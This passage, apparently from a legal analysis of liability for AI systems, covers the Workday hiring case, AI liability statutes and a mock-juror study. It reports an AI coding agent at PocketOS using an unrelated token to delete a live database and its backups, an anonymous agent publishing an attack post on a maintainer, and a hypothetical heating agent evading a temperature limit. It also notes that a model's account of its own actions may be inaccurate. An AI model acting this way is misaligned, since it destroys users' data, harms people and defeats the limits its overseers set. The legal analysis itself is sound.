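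Lin attributed the tools' conduct to Workday and treated Workday as acting for the employers. The first attribution took her almost no argument. She compared Workday to a benefits administrator that, in an older case, had used mortality tables to pay men more than women. If Workday were right, she reasoned, that administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program to do the same calculation. Like Air Canada's chatbot, the program would be the administrator's way of doing its job.

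The second attribution is unusual because agency law normally makes the principal liable for what the agent does, while these statutes make the agent liable for its own conduct. Lin applied the same idea to California's discrimination law in June 2026. She held that Workday's liability does not depend on whether its customers are liable, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, a note from Duane Morris, a law firm that follows the case.

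One difficulty with calling Workday an agent is that an agent is supposed to be under the principal's control, and Workday's customers can't inspect its scoring rules or supervise the scoring as it happens. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that they still have the right to control Workday in other ways, since they can cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the results and overrule a recommendation. Lin counted the customers' lack of tight control in favor of suing Workday, since suing the customers would have been enough if they had controlled it tightly.

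Chang says "agent" must have its common-law meaning, and relies on a 1992 Supreme Court decision that quoted this presumption from *CCNV v. Reid*, the copyright case about a sculpture. But *Reid* was about the word "employee," which requires more control than "agent" does. Workday uses its own tools and methods and serves thousands of clients, so it would almost certainly be an independent contractor under the *Reid* factors. Chang thinks the difference between the two standards mostly disappears once a right to control counts even if it isn't used. That seems optimistic here, because Workday's customers apparently have no right to dictate how its algorithms weigh a résumé. An attribution rule copied from work made for hire could therefore miss a vendor that ordinary agency law would reach.

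### The age claims and the fight over who decided

On May 16, 2025, Lin let Mobley's age claim proceed provisionally on behalf of other applicants aged forty and over. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) set a lenient standard because its only immediate effect was to let the parties notify people who might want to join. The group covers applicants since September 2020 whom Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" without recommending them, if the employer saw the result or the software rejected them automatically. Workday said that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period, though many of those applicants would not qualify for the group.

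Workday argued that the group was empty because Workday doesn't recommend anyone. Lin pointed to the company's Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares a résumé with a job posting and reports a "strong," "good," "fair" or "low" match. A low score could count as a denied recommendation even if a recruiter sent the rejection. But applicants the software sorted only by the employer's own criteria are outside the group, for the same reason that the spreadsheet maker is not an agent.

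A harder problem is that the software may learn its bias from the customer. Mobley alleges that one tool detects when an employer disfavors members of a protected group and then recommends fewer of them. If so, Workday's tool applies the employer's own prejudice to every new applicant. Lin did not decide how much of any disparity comes from the employers' preferences and how much from Workday's algorithms, saying only that evidence common to the whole group could answer this.

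Lin widened the group in July 2025 to include two features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before. In March 2026 she ruled, over Workday's objection, that the federal age law protects applicants from disparate impact, as HR Dive (2026) reports. In June she let California claims proceed even for people who live and applied elsewhere. Workday had allegedly designed, operated and controlled the tools from its California headquarters, according to MLex's *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims* (2026).

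More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge." It says that two companies built the three disputed features, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000.

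Workday's most interesting argument is that the plaintiffs report the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. If the plaintiffs did just as badly where the AI was off, the AI may not have caused those results. But individual applicants' experiences cannot show whether older applicants as a group did worse when the AI was on. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it.

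Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. She has not found that Workday's software discriminates or that Workday was anyone's agent. Chang suggests that whether Workday was an agent should depend on how much weight the software's output carries. Recruiters may be free to ignore a low score, but if they almost never do, the score is effectively the decision. That seems a sensible test, though it makes the vendor's status depend on whether its customers' recruiters have time to question the scores.

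### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its most accessible backups. The agent was Cursor, a tool from one company, running Claude Opus 4.6, a model from another, Anthropic. It deleted the data with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

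The aggregator bubbles.town summarizes Crane's account of the deletion. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume on Railway, and looked for a token, a kind of password for software, that would allow the deletion. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for deleting live data. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and it kept the backups on the same volume as the data, so deleting the volume deleted them too.

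The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy, which lacked recent reservations and customer signups. Railway later restored the data from separate disaster backups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*.

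Most of this account comes from Crane, who had reason to stress his suppliers' mistakes, and some comes from the agent. Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data and called its answer a written confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises skepticism about such self-reports. A language model can write a plausible explanation of its conduct whether or not it is accurate, so the logs of what the agent did would be better evidence. An employee's confession might count against the employer in court, but it is hard to see why the model's answer should count as an admission by Anthropic or Cursor's maker.

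### What each company controlled, gained and agreed to

PocketOS, the deployer, chose the agent, gave it the task and could have kept live credentials out of its reach. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* blames the loss partly on the company's decision to give an AI agent access to its live system. Crane's account differs slightly, in that the agent found a token whose power PocketOS had not understood. Leaving the token accessible did not amount to telling the agent to use it. For the control test, though, it is enough that PocketOS had the right to keep the token out of the agent's reach.

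Cursor's maker and Anthropic were both developers, but they controlled different things. The maker of a coding agent designs the software that turns a model's choices into commands, and can require that software to ask a person before running dangerous ones. Anthropic trained the model, so it had more influence over whether the model would stop at a mismatch or guess at a fix. Neither company chose the task or where PocketOS kept its tokens.

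Railway had nothing to do with the agent's reasoning, but it controlled how much damage a bad request could do by deciding what the token permitted, whether deletion needed confirmation and where the backups were. Because the request arrived with a valid PocketOS token, Railway could argue that it was entitled to treat the request as PocketOS's own, like the heater supplier who could not see the purchasing agent's spending limit. The argument is weaker for Railway than for the supplier because Railway designed the token, and it is odd to accept a token for changing web domains as permission to destroy a database.

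PocketOS stood to gain cheaper or faster programming, and its three suppliers earn money when customers use their services, but none of the four gained from the deletion.

Any claim by PocketOS against its suppliers would begin with its contracts. Software companies' standard terms usually limit their responsibility for errors, cap damages and exclude lost profits. If terms like these applied, PocketOS might recover very little from a supplier even if a court attributed the deletion to it. Chang expects Workday and its customers to divide their risks similarly, by promising to cover each other's losses. Neither Mobley nor the car rental companies signed such contracts, so the terms should not limit what they can claim.

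A court could attribute the deletion to PocketOS in a dispute with those customers and still hold a supplier partly responsible in a dispute with PocketOS. To a rental company, the agent was just the way PocketOS did its programming. But attributing the deletion to PocketOS does not establish whether PocketOS or Railway could more easily have prevented the loss, which is the useful question in a dispute between them.

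### An agent with no known operator

PocketOS knew which companies were involved, but a person harmed by an AI agent may not know who runs it. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the code, and the AI agent behind the account published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, as Willison (2026) describes. Shambaugh called it an agent "of unknown ownership" in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The three attribution tests could not help him at that point because each must be applied to a particular person or organization. Someone must have set the agent running, but a court can't order an unidentified person to pay. The operator later came forward anonymously and described supervising the agent very little and using models from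 several providers, according to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. That account is useful evidence of sponsorship and control, but Shambaugh would still need a legal name to sue the operator. The model providers would be easier to find, though he might first have to learn whose model wrote the post.

### One author but several defendants

Copyright's organizational-author rules usually result in one author, so that someone who wants to reprint an article or adapt a comic knows whom to ask. The Dreamwriter ruling and the French rule on collective works both provide a single party to ask, however many people contributed.

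American copyright law allows joint authors, as CCNV and Reid might have been, but only if they meant to combine their work. Anthropic, Railway, PocketOS and Cursor's maker never intended to delete a database together, so the joint authorship rule would not treat them as a group.

Courts can divide liability among several organizations instead of assigning it to one. If a delivery robot injures a cyclist, a court might put 50% of the fault on the store that deployed it, 30% on the developer and 20% on the company that maintained it. In some American states, the cyclist could collect a $20,000 loss entirely from the store, which could then claim $6,000 from the developer and $4,000 from the maintenance company. In other states, each would owe only its own share. Some newer laws specifically address how fault is divided between AI developers and deployers. Adding a defendant may make it more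 likely that somebody can pay, without increasing the cyclist's loss, whereas adding an author reduces what the other authors earn.

Lin's example of the secretly biased tool shows what could go wrong if a court had to choose one author for each rejection. The employer would be the natural choice, because it advertised the job and sent the rejection in its own name. But the employer knew nothing about the bias, and the vendor that did know would no longer be responsible for the decision. Treating the rejection as the act of both companies avoids this. To make the template work for AI agents, courts should therefore change it by applying it to each organization separately, so that finding one to be the author doesn't rule out the others.

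### The three tests for each company

The table gives the results if the activity is screening applicants in Mobley's case and programming in PocketOS's. Mobley's allegations are still unproven, so the answers for Workday and its customers assume he is right about what the software does.

| Company | Sponsorship | Control | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers that use Workday | Yes | Yes, over whether to use the AI and follow it | Yes |
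| Workday | Yes, for screening as a service | Yes, over how the AI scores | Yes |
| PocketOS | Yes | Yes, over the task and the agent's access | Yes |
| Cursor's maker | Doubtful | Partly, over the agent's software | Yes |
| Anthropic | Weak | Partly, over the model's behavior | Yes |
| Railway | No | Only over its own servers | Not from the agent's work |

The benefit test hardly distinguishes these companies, because every company in a supply chain expects to make money. The control test better shows what each company could have done differently, but more than one company meets it.

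Sponsorship is the main way to distinguish among these organizations, and it favors attributing the acts to the deployers, because the employers advertised the jobs and PocketOS started the programming task. Workday did not open any of the vacancies Mobley applied for. But applicants created accounts on its platform, some took Workday-branded tests, and it offered screening as a service, so it was more than an unseen supplier. Cursor's maker also sells a service under its own name, but the people who lost reservations had no reason to know about it. Anthropic was further removed, since it supplied a model for another company's product.

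Railway fails the sponsorship test and controlled only its own servers. PocketOS could still argue that Railway was careless to let a domain token delete a live database without confirmation. That claim would concern Railway's own design, so it wouldn't require attributing the agent's conduct to Railway.

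## Laws that name the responsible organization in advance

Judge Lin must decide, years after the employers rejected Mobley, whether Workday acted for them. Legislatures can settle some of these questions before anyone is harmed, and several have tried. Britain goes furthest by requiring a named company to take responsibility for each self-driving car, while California has only barred defendants from blaming the AI.

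### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code (Assembly Bill 316), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). The section defines AI broadly enough to include chatbots and hiring software as well as agents.

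The problem was still mostly hypothetical when the legislature took it up. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for senators, the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used the defense successfully. Its one example of an attempt was Air Canada's, which a tribunal rejected without any such statute.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about the AI, even evidence about what caused the harm. According to *AB 316*, a later analysis by the California Legislature, amendments in September 2025 clarified that defendants can still raise any other affirmative defense, offer evidence about causation or foreseeability, and argue that someone else was partly at fault.

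Suppose a property manager in Truckee, California, has an AI agent run the heating in its apartment buildings and tells it to cut fuel costs. One January night the agent shuts down a boiler, and a tenant gets hypothermia. The manager can't defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. But the tenant still has to prove that the manager owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her illness. This is easy if the manager never set a minimum temperature. If it set one, tested the agent for a whole winter and installed an alarm, and the agent got around all of this by putting the boiler into maintenance mode, the manager may have breached no duty, and the tenant would then lose her negligence claim. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the committee that the bill would not make cases any easier for plaintiffs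 to prove.

It is also unclear how much of the autonomy defense is gone. In negligence law, an independent act by someone else can break the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the harm, especially if nobody could have foreseen the act. A defendant who blames an autonomous AI is treating the AI as the independent actor. Section 1714.46 forbids this defense but still allows evidence that the harm was unforeseeable. The manager's lawyer could therefore argue that nobody could have expected the agent to find the maintenance mode, rather than that the agent acted by itself. California's courts will have to decide when the foreseeability argument is just the forbidden defense reworded.

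Some claims require knowledge, such as LASST's claim that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems. Losing the defense doesn't prove that the defendant had that knowledge.

The section does not really use any of the three tests. Developing or modifying a system involves control, and using one is closer to sponsorship, but any of these activities is enough for the section to apply. The bill's author argued that companies that benefit from AI should be responsible for the harm it does, but the text doesn't mention benefit. The section also treats the developer, the property manager and a company that customized the agent alike, so it can't help a court choose among them.

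### Names and trademarks in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes providers from deployers. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The definition of a provider is close to the sponsorship test, while that of a deployer is closer to the control test. A company can be both, for example if it orders a custom chatbot and runs it on its website under its own name.

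A staffing firm that sells another company's résumé-scoring software under its own brand generally becomes the software's provider, although the two companies can agree to divide the duties differently. A deployer also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a "high-risk" system, a category that includes most hiring software.

However, these labels determine who must prevent harm, not who must pay for it. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks and document how it works, while the deployer must follow the instructions and assign people to oversee it. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) notes that the EU has postponed many of the high-risk duties because the technical standards and procedures weren't ready. The postponed duties will generally apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to certain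 AI systems built into regulated products from August 2028.

### A manufacturer that can still send updates

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, injured people can claim compensation from a manufacturer by showing that its product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the developer counts as its manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) adds that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable in the same way.

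Under the directive, how long this responsibility lasts depends on the manufacturer's control of the product. Under the 1985 rules, manufacturers could usually escape liability for defects that arose after they had put a product into circulation. Under the new rules, a product remains in the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, itself or through another company, even if it never does. A toaster leaves its maker's control when it is sold, but the developer of an online agent may keep control of it for as long as anyone uses it.

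The directive's preamble also states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behavior causes harm. This goes well beyond California's rule, which only removes one defense. Liability still requires that the product lack the safety the public is entitled to expect, and in most countries manufacturers will be able to avoid it by proving that the defect could not have been discovered given the state of scientific knowledge. Manufacturers can't avoid liability for a defective product through warnings alone, although warnings helped the chatbot provider in Hangzhou.

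A tenant who got hypothermia could use the directive against the heating agent's developer, but hardly anyone in the disputes described so far could use it. It compensates only human beings, which excludes PocketOS, Hugging Face and Campact. It covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data, but it excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. It also excludes purely financial loss, so it would not have helped Moffatt, and discrimination, so it would not help Mobley. If an agent deleted someone's family photographs, the owner could claim the cost of recovering them, unless a free backup existed. ActuIA notes that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent, which the directive won't change.

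The directive also does little about deployers. The property manager didn't make the heating agent and wouldn't become its manufacturer just by using it. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but later dropped it. In October 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the European Parliament was split over bringing such rules back.

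### Which countries will be ready by December 9

The new product liability rules apply to products marketed after December 9, 2026, but each member state must first put them into its own law. Hungary did so in December 2025 (Faegre Drinker, 2026). By August 2026, Croatia and Lithuania had too, and eight other countries, including Germany, had published bills, according to LexBlog's *EU member states begin rolling out new product liability rules* (2025, since updated). Germany's bill had its first reading in March, when the government planned for the law to start on December 9 (A&O Shearman, *Germany*). Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) still gave that date on December 1.

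Austria will probably be late. Consultation on the Austrian draft ended on November 12, and by December 4 the government had not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). People generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. If the boiler were in Vienna and the agent went on sale on December 15, the tenant might therefore have to rely on the old Austrian rules or try to sue the state for its delay, while a tenant in Budapest could sue the developer under the new rules.

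National laws will still differ after every country has passed one. For example, the early laws already differ on compensation for non-material damage, such as pain and suffering, according to LexBlog.

### One company for each self-driving car

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to copyright's rule of naming a single author. Before a car may legally drive itself on public roads, the government has to authorize it and designate an "authorised self-driving entity," which will probably be the car's manufacturer or the developer of its driving software. This company must be reputable, financially sound and able to meet its obligations. It must ensure that the car continues to drive safely and legally, and the government can fine it or withdraw the authorization if it doesn't. The Act also provides for a licensed operator for journeys in which nobody on board has to be ready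 to take over.

The person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge." While the car drives itself, they generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives, though they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. The rule should keep people who are merely sitting in an authorized car from taking the blame, as the safety driver did after Uber's fatal crash in Arizona.

Under an earlier statute from 2018, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must first compensate the victims and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. British law thus separates responsibility for the driving from the duty to pay victims, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to sue the authorized entity or wait while a carmaker and a software company argue over liability.

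This is mainly a sponsorship test, because a company has to put itself forward and accept the designation. Control is a condition of authorization, so the regulator checks it before the car is on the road and nobody has to reconstruct it after a crash. The government plans to have the full system running only in the second half of 2027, so it has not yet been tested in full. The system also depends on things that cars have and most AI agents lack, such as license plates, compulsory insurance and government inspection.

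### Shared fault in Colorado

Colorado divides responsibility between the developer and the deployer. In 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one on automated decision-making. The new law applies when software "materially influences" an important decision about someone, for instance by scoring or ranking people (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The software's output doesn't have to be the main factor, but its effect must be more than trivial. If the decision breaks existing discrimination law, both the developer and the deployer can be liable, and DLA Piper (2026) reports that courts will divide liability according to their relative fault.

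Colorado's law would have made much of the argument in *Mobley* unnecessary. Workday allegedly scored and ranked applicants, so under that law the plaintiffs would not need to show that Workday was the employers' agent. They would still have to prove unlawful discrimination. The law excludes spreadsheets that require human analysis, much as Lin's test does.

The Colorado rule is closest to the control test, though it is based on the software's actual influence on a decision. Dividing liability by fault should keep the rule from rewarding lax supervision, since an employer who never checks the scores may be at fault for that reason.

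Developers and deployers can't use contracts to shift responsibility for these discrimination claims, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Lowenstein Sandler adds that the law voids indemnification clauses, in which one company promises to cover another's losses. This protects a small employer from a large vendor that would otherwise make it pay for a biased algorithm. It also prevents two well-informed companies from assigning the risk to whichever can insure it more cheaply. The ban does little for victims directly, but it preserves each company's reason to be careful.

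The law no longer requires impact assessments or a risk management program. Goodwin expects the liability rules to encourage companies to keep some of these measures, since a company with no records will struggle to show that the other company was more at fault. Davis Polk gives January 1, 2027, as the starting date, if the attorney general finishes the necessary rules in time.

### Contracts that no human has read

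The oldest of these rules is about contracts and comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which an American body that drafts model laws for the states completed in 1999. Nearly every state has adopted it. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that a person uses to initiate an action or respond to electronic records without human review. Two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. So the garden company couldn't reject the order for $45,000 of patio heaters just because no employee had seen it.

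A separate provision of the Act determines whose contract it is. An electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person," which is nearly circular. The drafters' official comments are more helpful. They count what a person does through an electronic agent as that person's act and describe the agent as the person's tool. The drafters reason that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for its results because the tool has no will of its own. This reasoning resembles DeMott's instrument view and suggests attributing the agent's acts to the deployer, or to the shopper in the case of Perplexity's Comet. It is mostly a sponsorship test, since it depends on who put the program to work.

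The drafters knew this reasoning might become outdated. They assumed that a program could act only within its preset instructions, but they thought AI might one day learn from experience and write new instructions for itself. They expected courts to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly if that happened. They didn't say whether the person using such a program should still be bound by everything it did.

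For the heaters, the Act probably settles that a contract can exist and that the garden company is the natural party to it. Ordinary contract and agency law must still determine whether the private $10,000 limit matters. The Act also doesn't cover the false assurance about overdue bills, except perhaps by helping to show that the company sent it. The rule can be this simple partly because both sides of a contract have chosen to deal with each other. The Act applies only if they have agreed to do business electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from their behavior.

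### What the UK Taskforce settles and leaves open

England has no general statute on AI liability, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks it can mostly do without one. In its July 2026 statement, the Taskforce reasons that software can't be liable, so any liability must fall on a person or company in the supply chain. Contracts will usually decide which, and negligence law will fill many of the gaps. The Taskforce rejects vicarious liability for AI itself. The closest it comes to a rule for agents is its view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*).

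So an English court might well reject the autonomy defense without a statute like California's. The Taskforce is more lenient toward developers when a criminal misuses an AI system. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the Taskforce's comparison with a knife manufacturer, who must know that some customers will stab people but is generally not liable when one does. The criminal's independent decision usually breaks the chain of causation, whereas an AI system's own choice usually doesn't. The difference has little to do with how much control the developer had. A victim can sue the criminal, but might have nobody to sue if the AI system's choice broke the chain.

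The result depends largely on how broadly one reads "of the kind." Any property manager could foresee the act if its kind is turning the heating down too far, but perhaps nobody could if its kind is using a boiler's maintenance mode to evade a temperature limit. The sponsorship test has the same difficulty.

The phrase "developer and/or deployer" also leaves open which of them is liable. The Taskforce thinks that companies developing general-purpose models will seldom be liable for uses they couldn't foresee. In *AI liability*, A&O Shearman therefore describe a "squeezed middle" of businesses that build applications on those models and may be unable to pass the liability up or down the supply chain. The Taskforce also suggests that such a business is more likely to owe a duty of care if it has sent updates to deal with risks. A&O Shearman worry that this could discourage updates, although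 they expect the danger of not sending them to outweigh this effect. The EU avoids the problem by considering whether a manufacturer can send updates, regardless of whether it does.

Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe the Taskforce's example of a harm with several causes. Two waste plants, one run by people and the other by AI, each carelessly release the same amount of waste into a river. Neither amount alone would exceed a pollution limit, but together they do. A court could hold both operators liable because each contributed materially to the damage. The same reasoning might apply when a developer's careless design and a deployer's careless instructions combine to cause harm.

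The statement leaves out some of the hardest questions about agents. It doesn't cover how AI systems form contracts, as Whittaker points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, so it doesn't answer the question about the patio heaters. A&O Shearman report that the Taskforce discusses agents that divide a goal into smaller tasks and complete them with little human help. The Taskforce acknowledges that, at higher levels of autonomy, courts may find it hard to hold AI companies liable unless tort law develops further.

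A victim may also find that nobody was at fault. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes liability without fault, but it probably covers AI only as part of a physical product, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that starts a fire, and not an online agent. The Law Commission is reviewing this. Until the law changes, people hurt by a carefully designed and supervised online agent would mostly have to bear the loss themselves, unless a contract or a special duty such as a hospital's protects them.

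### Rogue agents and the preference for lawsuits in Washington

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rejects the idea of a rogue agent. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) reports his warning in September 2026 that accountability lies with the humans who operate AI, not with their tools. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, takes this to mean that responsibility will fall on whoever wrote the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. Writing the instructions and granting the authority fit the control test well, but controlling the evidence is more a practical matter of who can prove what happened.

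Two years earlier, Ferguson had seemed more sympathetic to AI companies. As a commissioner, he opposed the FTC's action against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that Ferguson argued that punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the agency's powers. The two positions are compatible if we distinguish what customers do with a tool from what a company's own agent does, which is roughly the distinction the Taskforce makes.

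Ferguson's remarks concern how the FTC enforces consumer protection law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and they don't bind courts. Zweifel-Keegan thinks this law covers the acts of autonomous agents but that criminal hacking laws may not. The FTC could therefore act against a company whose agent deceived customers even if the company had a good defense under the statutes Amazon used against Perplexity. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, the agency plans to seek information and testimony from executives at leading AI developers about the dangers their technology poses to consumers.

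The White House would rather leave AI safety to lawsuits than write new rules, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Experts doubt that existing American law covers rogue agents, and members of Congress are drafting bills. Two bills introduced in the Senate in 2025 differ sharply on who should be liable. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their AI, provided the developers publish certain information about it. This would often leave the professional responsible for the error. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

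Relying on lawsuits makes sense if existing law already makes clear whom to sue, but with rogue agents that is in doubt. Courts would have to develop the attribution rule in the same cases that are supposed to make companies careful, and companies can't easily adjust their behavior to a rule that doesn't exist yet.

### Choosing a defendant before or after the harm

The best argument for naming someone in advance is that it saves victims time. Mobley sued in February 2023, and almost four years later no court has decided whether Workday was the employers' agent. A pedestrian hit by an authorized car in Britain would already know to claim from the insurer. The named company also knows it will be responsible, so it can buy insurance and adjust its prices. Naming the company at the start avoids the uncertainty that the Supreme Court disliked in an actual-control test in *CCNV v. Reid*.

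But legislatures can be slow too. The EU passed the AI Act in 2024, and many of its duties for high-risk systems won't apply until the end of 2027. By then, companies may be using agents in ways the drafters didn't consider. A court can at least apply a test of sponsorship, control and benefit to an agent that nobody had imagined when the test was written.

A law that names the responsible organization in advance must also define which activities it covers, and it doesn't help anyone harmed outside that definition. The EU directive identifies a manufacturer very clearly but offers nothing to people who have lost only money, the most likely harm from a shopping or banking agent. Extending liability without fault to every financial loss would be risky, since one faulty update could cost millions of users money on the same day. But the narrower rule leaves a large share of ordinary agent mistakes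 to contract and negligence law.

The law may also designate a company that isn't at fault. If a car's software is sound but its owner has ignored a required update, making the developer pay would give the owner less reason to install the next one. Britain's 2018 law deals with this by letting insurers limit or recover what they pay in some cases of missing updates. More generally, the company that pays first needs a right to recover from the one at fault. The companies may then argue about who had control, but they have logs and lawyers to do so, and the victim has already been paid.

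Companies may try to choose which organization is designated. A developer could set up a subsidiary with little money, name it as the organization responsible for every agent, and let it go bankrupt after the first serious accident. Requiring the designated organization to be financially sound, as Britain does, makes this harder, but it also keeps some small startups out of the market. That barrier seems acceptable for cars but excessive for an agent that sorts e-mail.

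Some operators will also never come forward. The person who ran the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh started it without asking anyone's permission and would probably not have applied for a license, and criminals certainly wouldn't. A designation rule works best where the activity is hard to hide, and a program on a rented server is much easier to hide than a car on a public road.

American copyright law already combines the two approaches. The parties to some commissions can settle authorship in a signed agreement, and courts apply the employment test to the rest. A liability statute could similarly let a company register as the responsible party for an agent before switching it on, and have courts apply the tests of sponsorship, control and benefit to unregistered agents. Companies would need an incentive to register, such as a cap on damages, because they have much less to gain from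 accepting liability than from claiming authorship.

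## Where mock jurors put an AI system's share of the fault

When no company has registered as responsible for an agent, someone has to decide after the harm who was at fault. In American injury cases, that is often a jury, and many states ask jurors to divide the fault among the parties in percentages. Jurors can't give a share to an AI system, but some may still blame it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, studied where that blame goes once people learn that the AI cannot bear fault. It often went to the victim or the person using the AI rather than the company behind it.

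### Three rounds of dividing fault

The researchers recruited 199 American adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and registered their hypotheses before collecting data. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree, unlike most American adults. They read short written cases alone, without witnesses, lawyers or fellow jurors.

Participants first learned that a party is at fault if a reasonably careful party would have acted differently, the harm would probably not have happened if it had done so, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. A surgeon who operates without washing his hands and whose patient dies of an infection meets all three conditions.

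Each participant then judged two of four cases. In each case, someone loses $100,000 and sues both the user of an AI system and Z Inc., the company that developed and deployed the system. None of them meant to cause the harm.

- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer's voice, one with Z Inc.'s AI and the others with ordinary software. A scammer plays one of them to her husband, who pays a ransom without calling her. Nobody knows which recording it was.
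- **Weight-loss plan:** A man with a kidney condition gets an AI-written diet from a friend, who also suggests fasting. He ignores the AI's advice to see a doctor, and the fasting damages his kidneys.
- **Leaked manuscript:** An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to the AI for feedback. Z Inc. trains the AI on it, strangers extract long passages, and the author loses his book deal.
- **Data loss:** A restaurant owner asks the AI to fix his slow website. It deletes the records of an electronics store on the same server, whose owner had ignored two e-mails recommending backups.

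In the first round, participants divided the fault among the victim, Z Inc., the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person, and they divided the fault again among the other three. Before the third round, participants learned some of the rules for converting fault into money, and an on-screen calculator showed them what each division would mean for the victim and the defendants.

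### Who blamed the AI

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. Across all cases, the AI received a share of the fault in 97 of 389 verdicts, or about a quarter. Participants blamed it most often in the leaked manuscript case (40%) and the data loss case (37%), where Z Inc.'s product had helped cause the harm. They blamed it much less often in the fake kidnapping case (16%) and the weight-loss plan case (9.5%), where nothing showed that the product had contributed.

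One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had deleted the files "without checking with anyone first." The same participant put no separate blame on Z Inc., which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion." This reasoning is very close to the autonomy defense that California now forbids, though no defendant had suggested it. A statute can keep a company's lawyer from making the argument more easily than it can keep jurors from thinking of it themselves.

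Other participants saw the AI as dependent on the company. One gave the AI 35% of the fault in the same case while noting that it could delete files only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to." Seeing AI as humanlike doesn't seem to explain much of the blame, since participants who thought that the AI systems they use every day can plan, or can feel pain, gave the AI at most slightly more fault than other participants did.

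### Why the estimate runs from 27% to 73%

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that moves from the AI to the victim or the user. The amount they found depends on where one thinks the fault should have gone.

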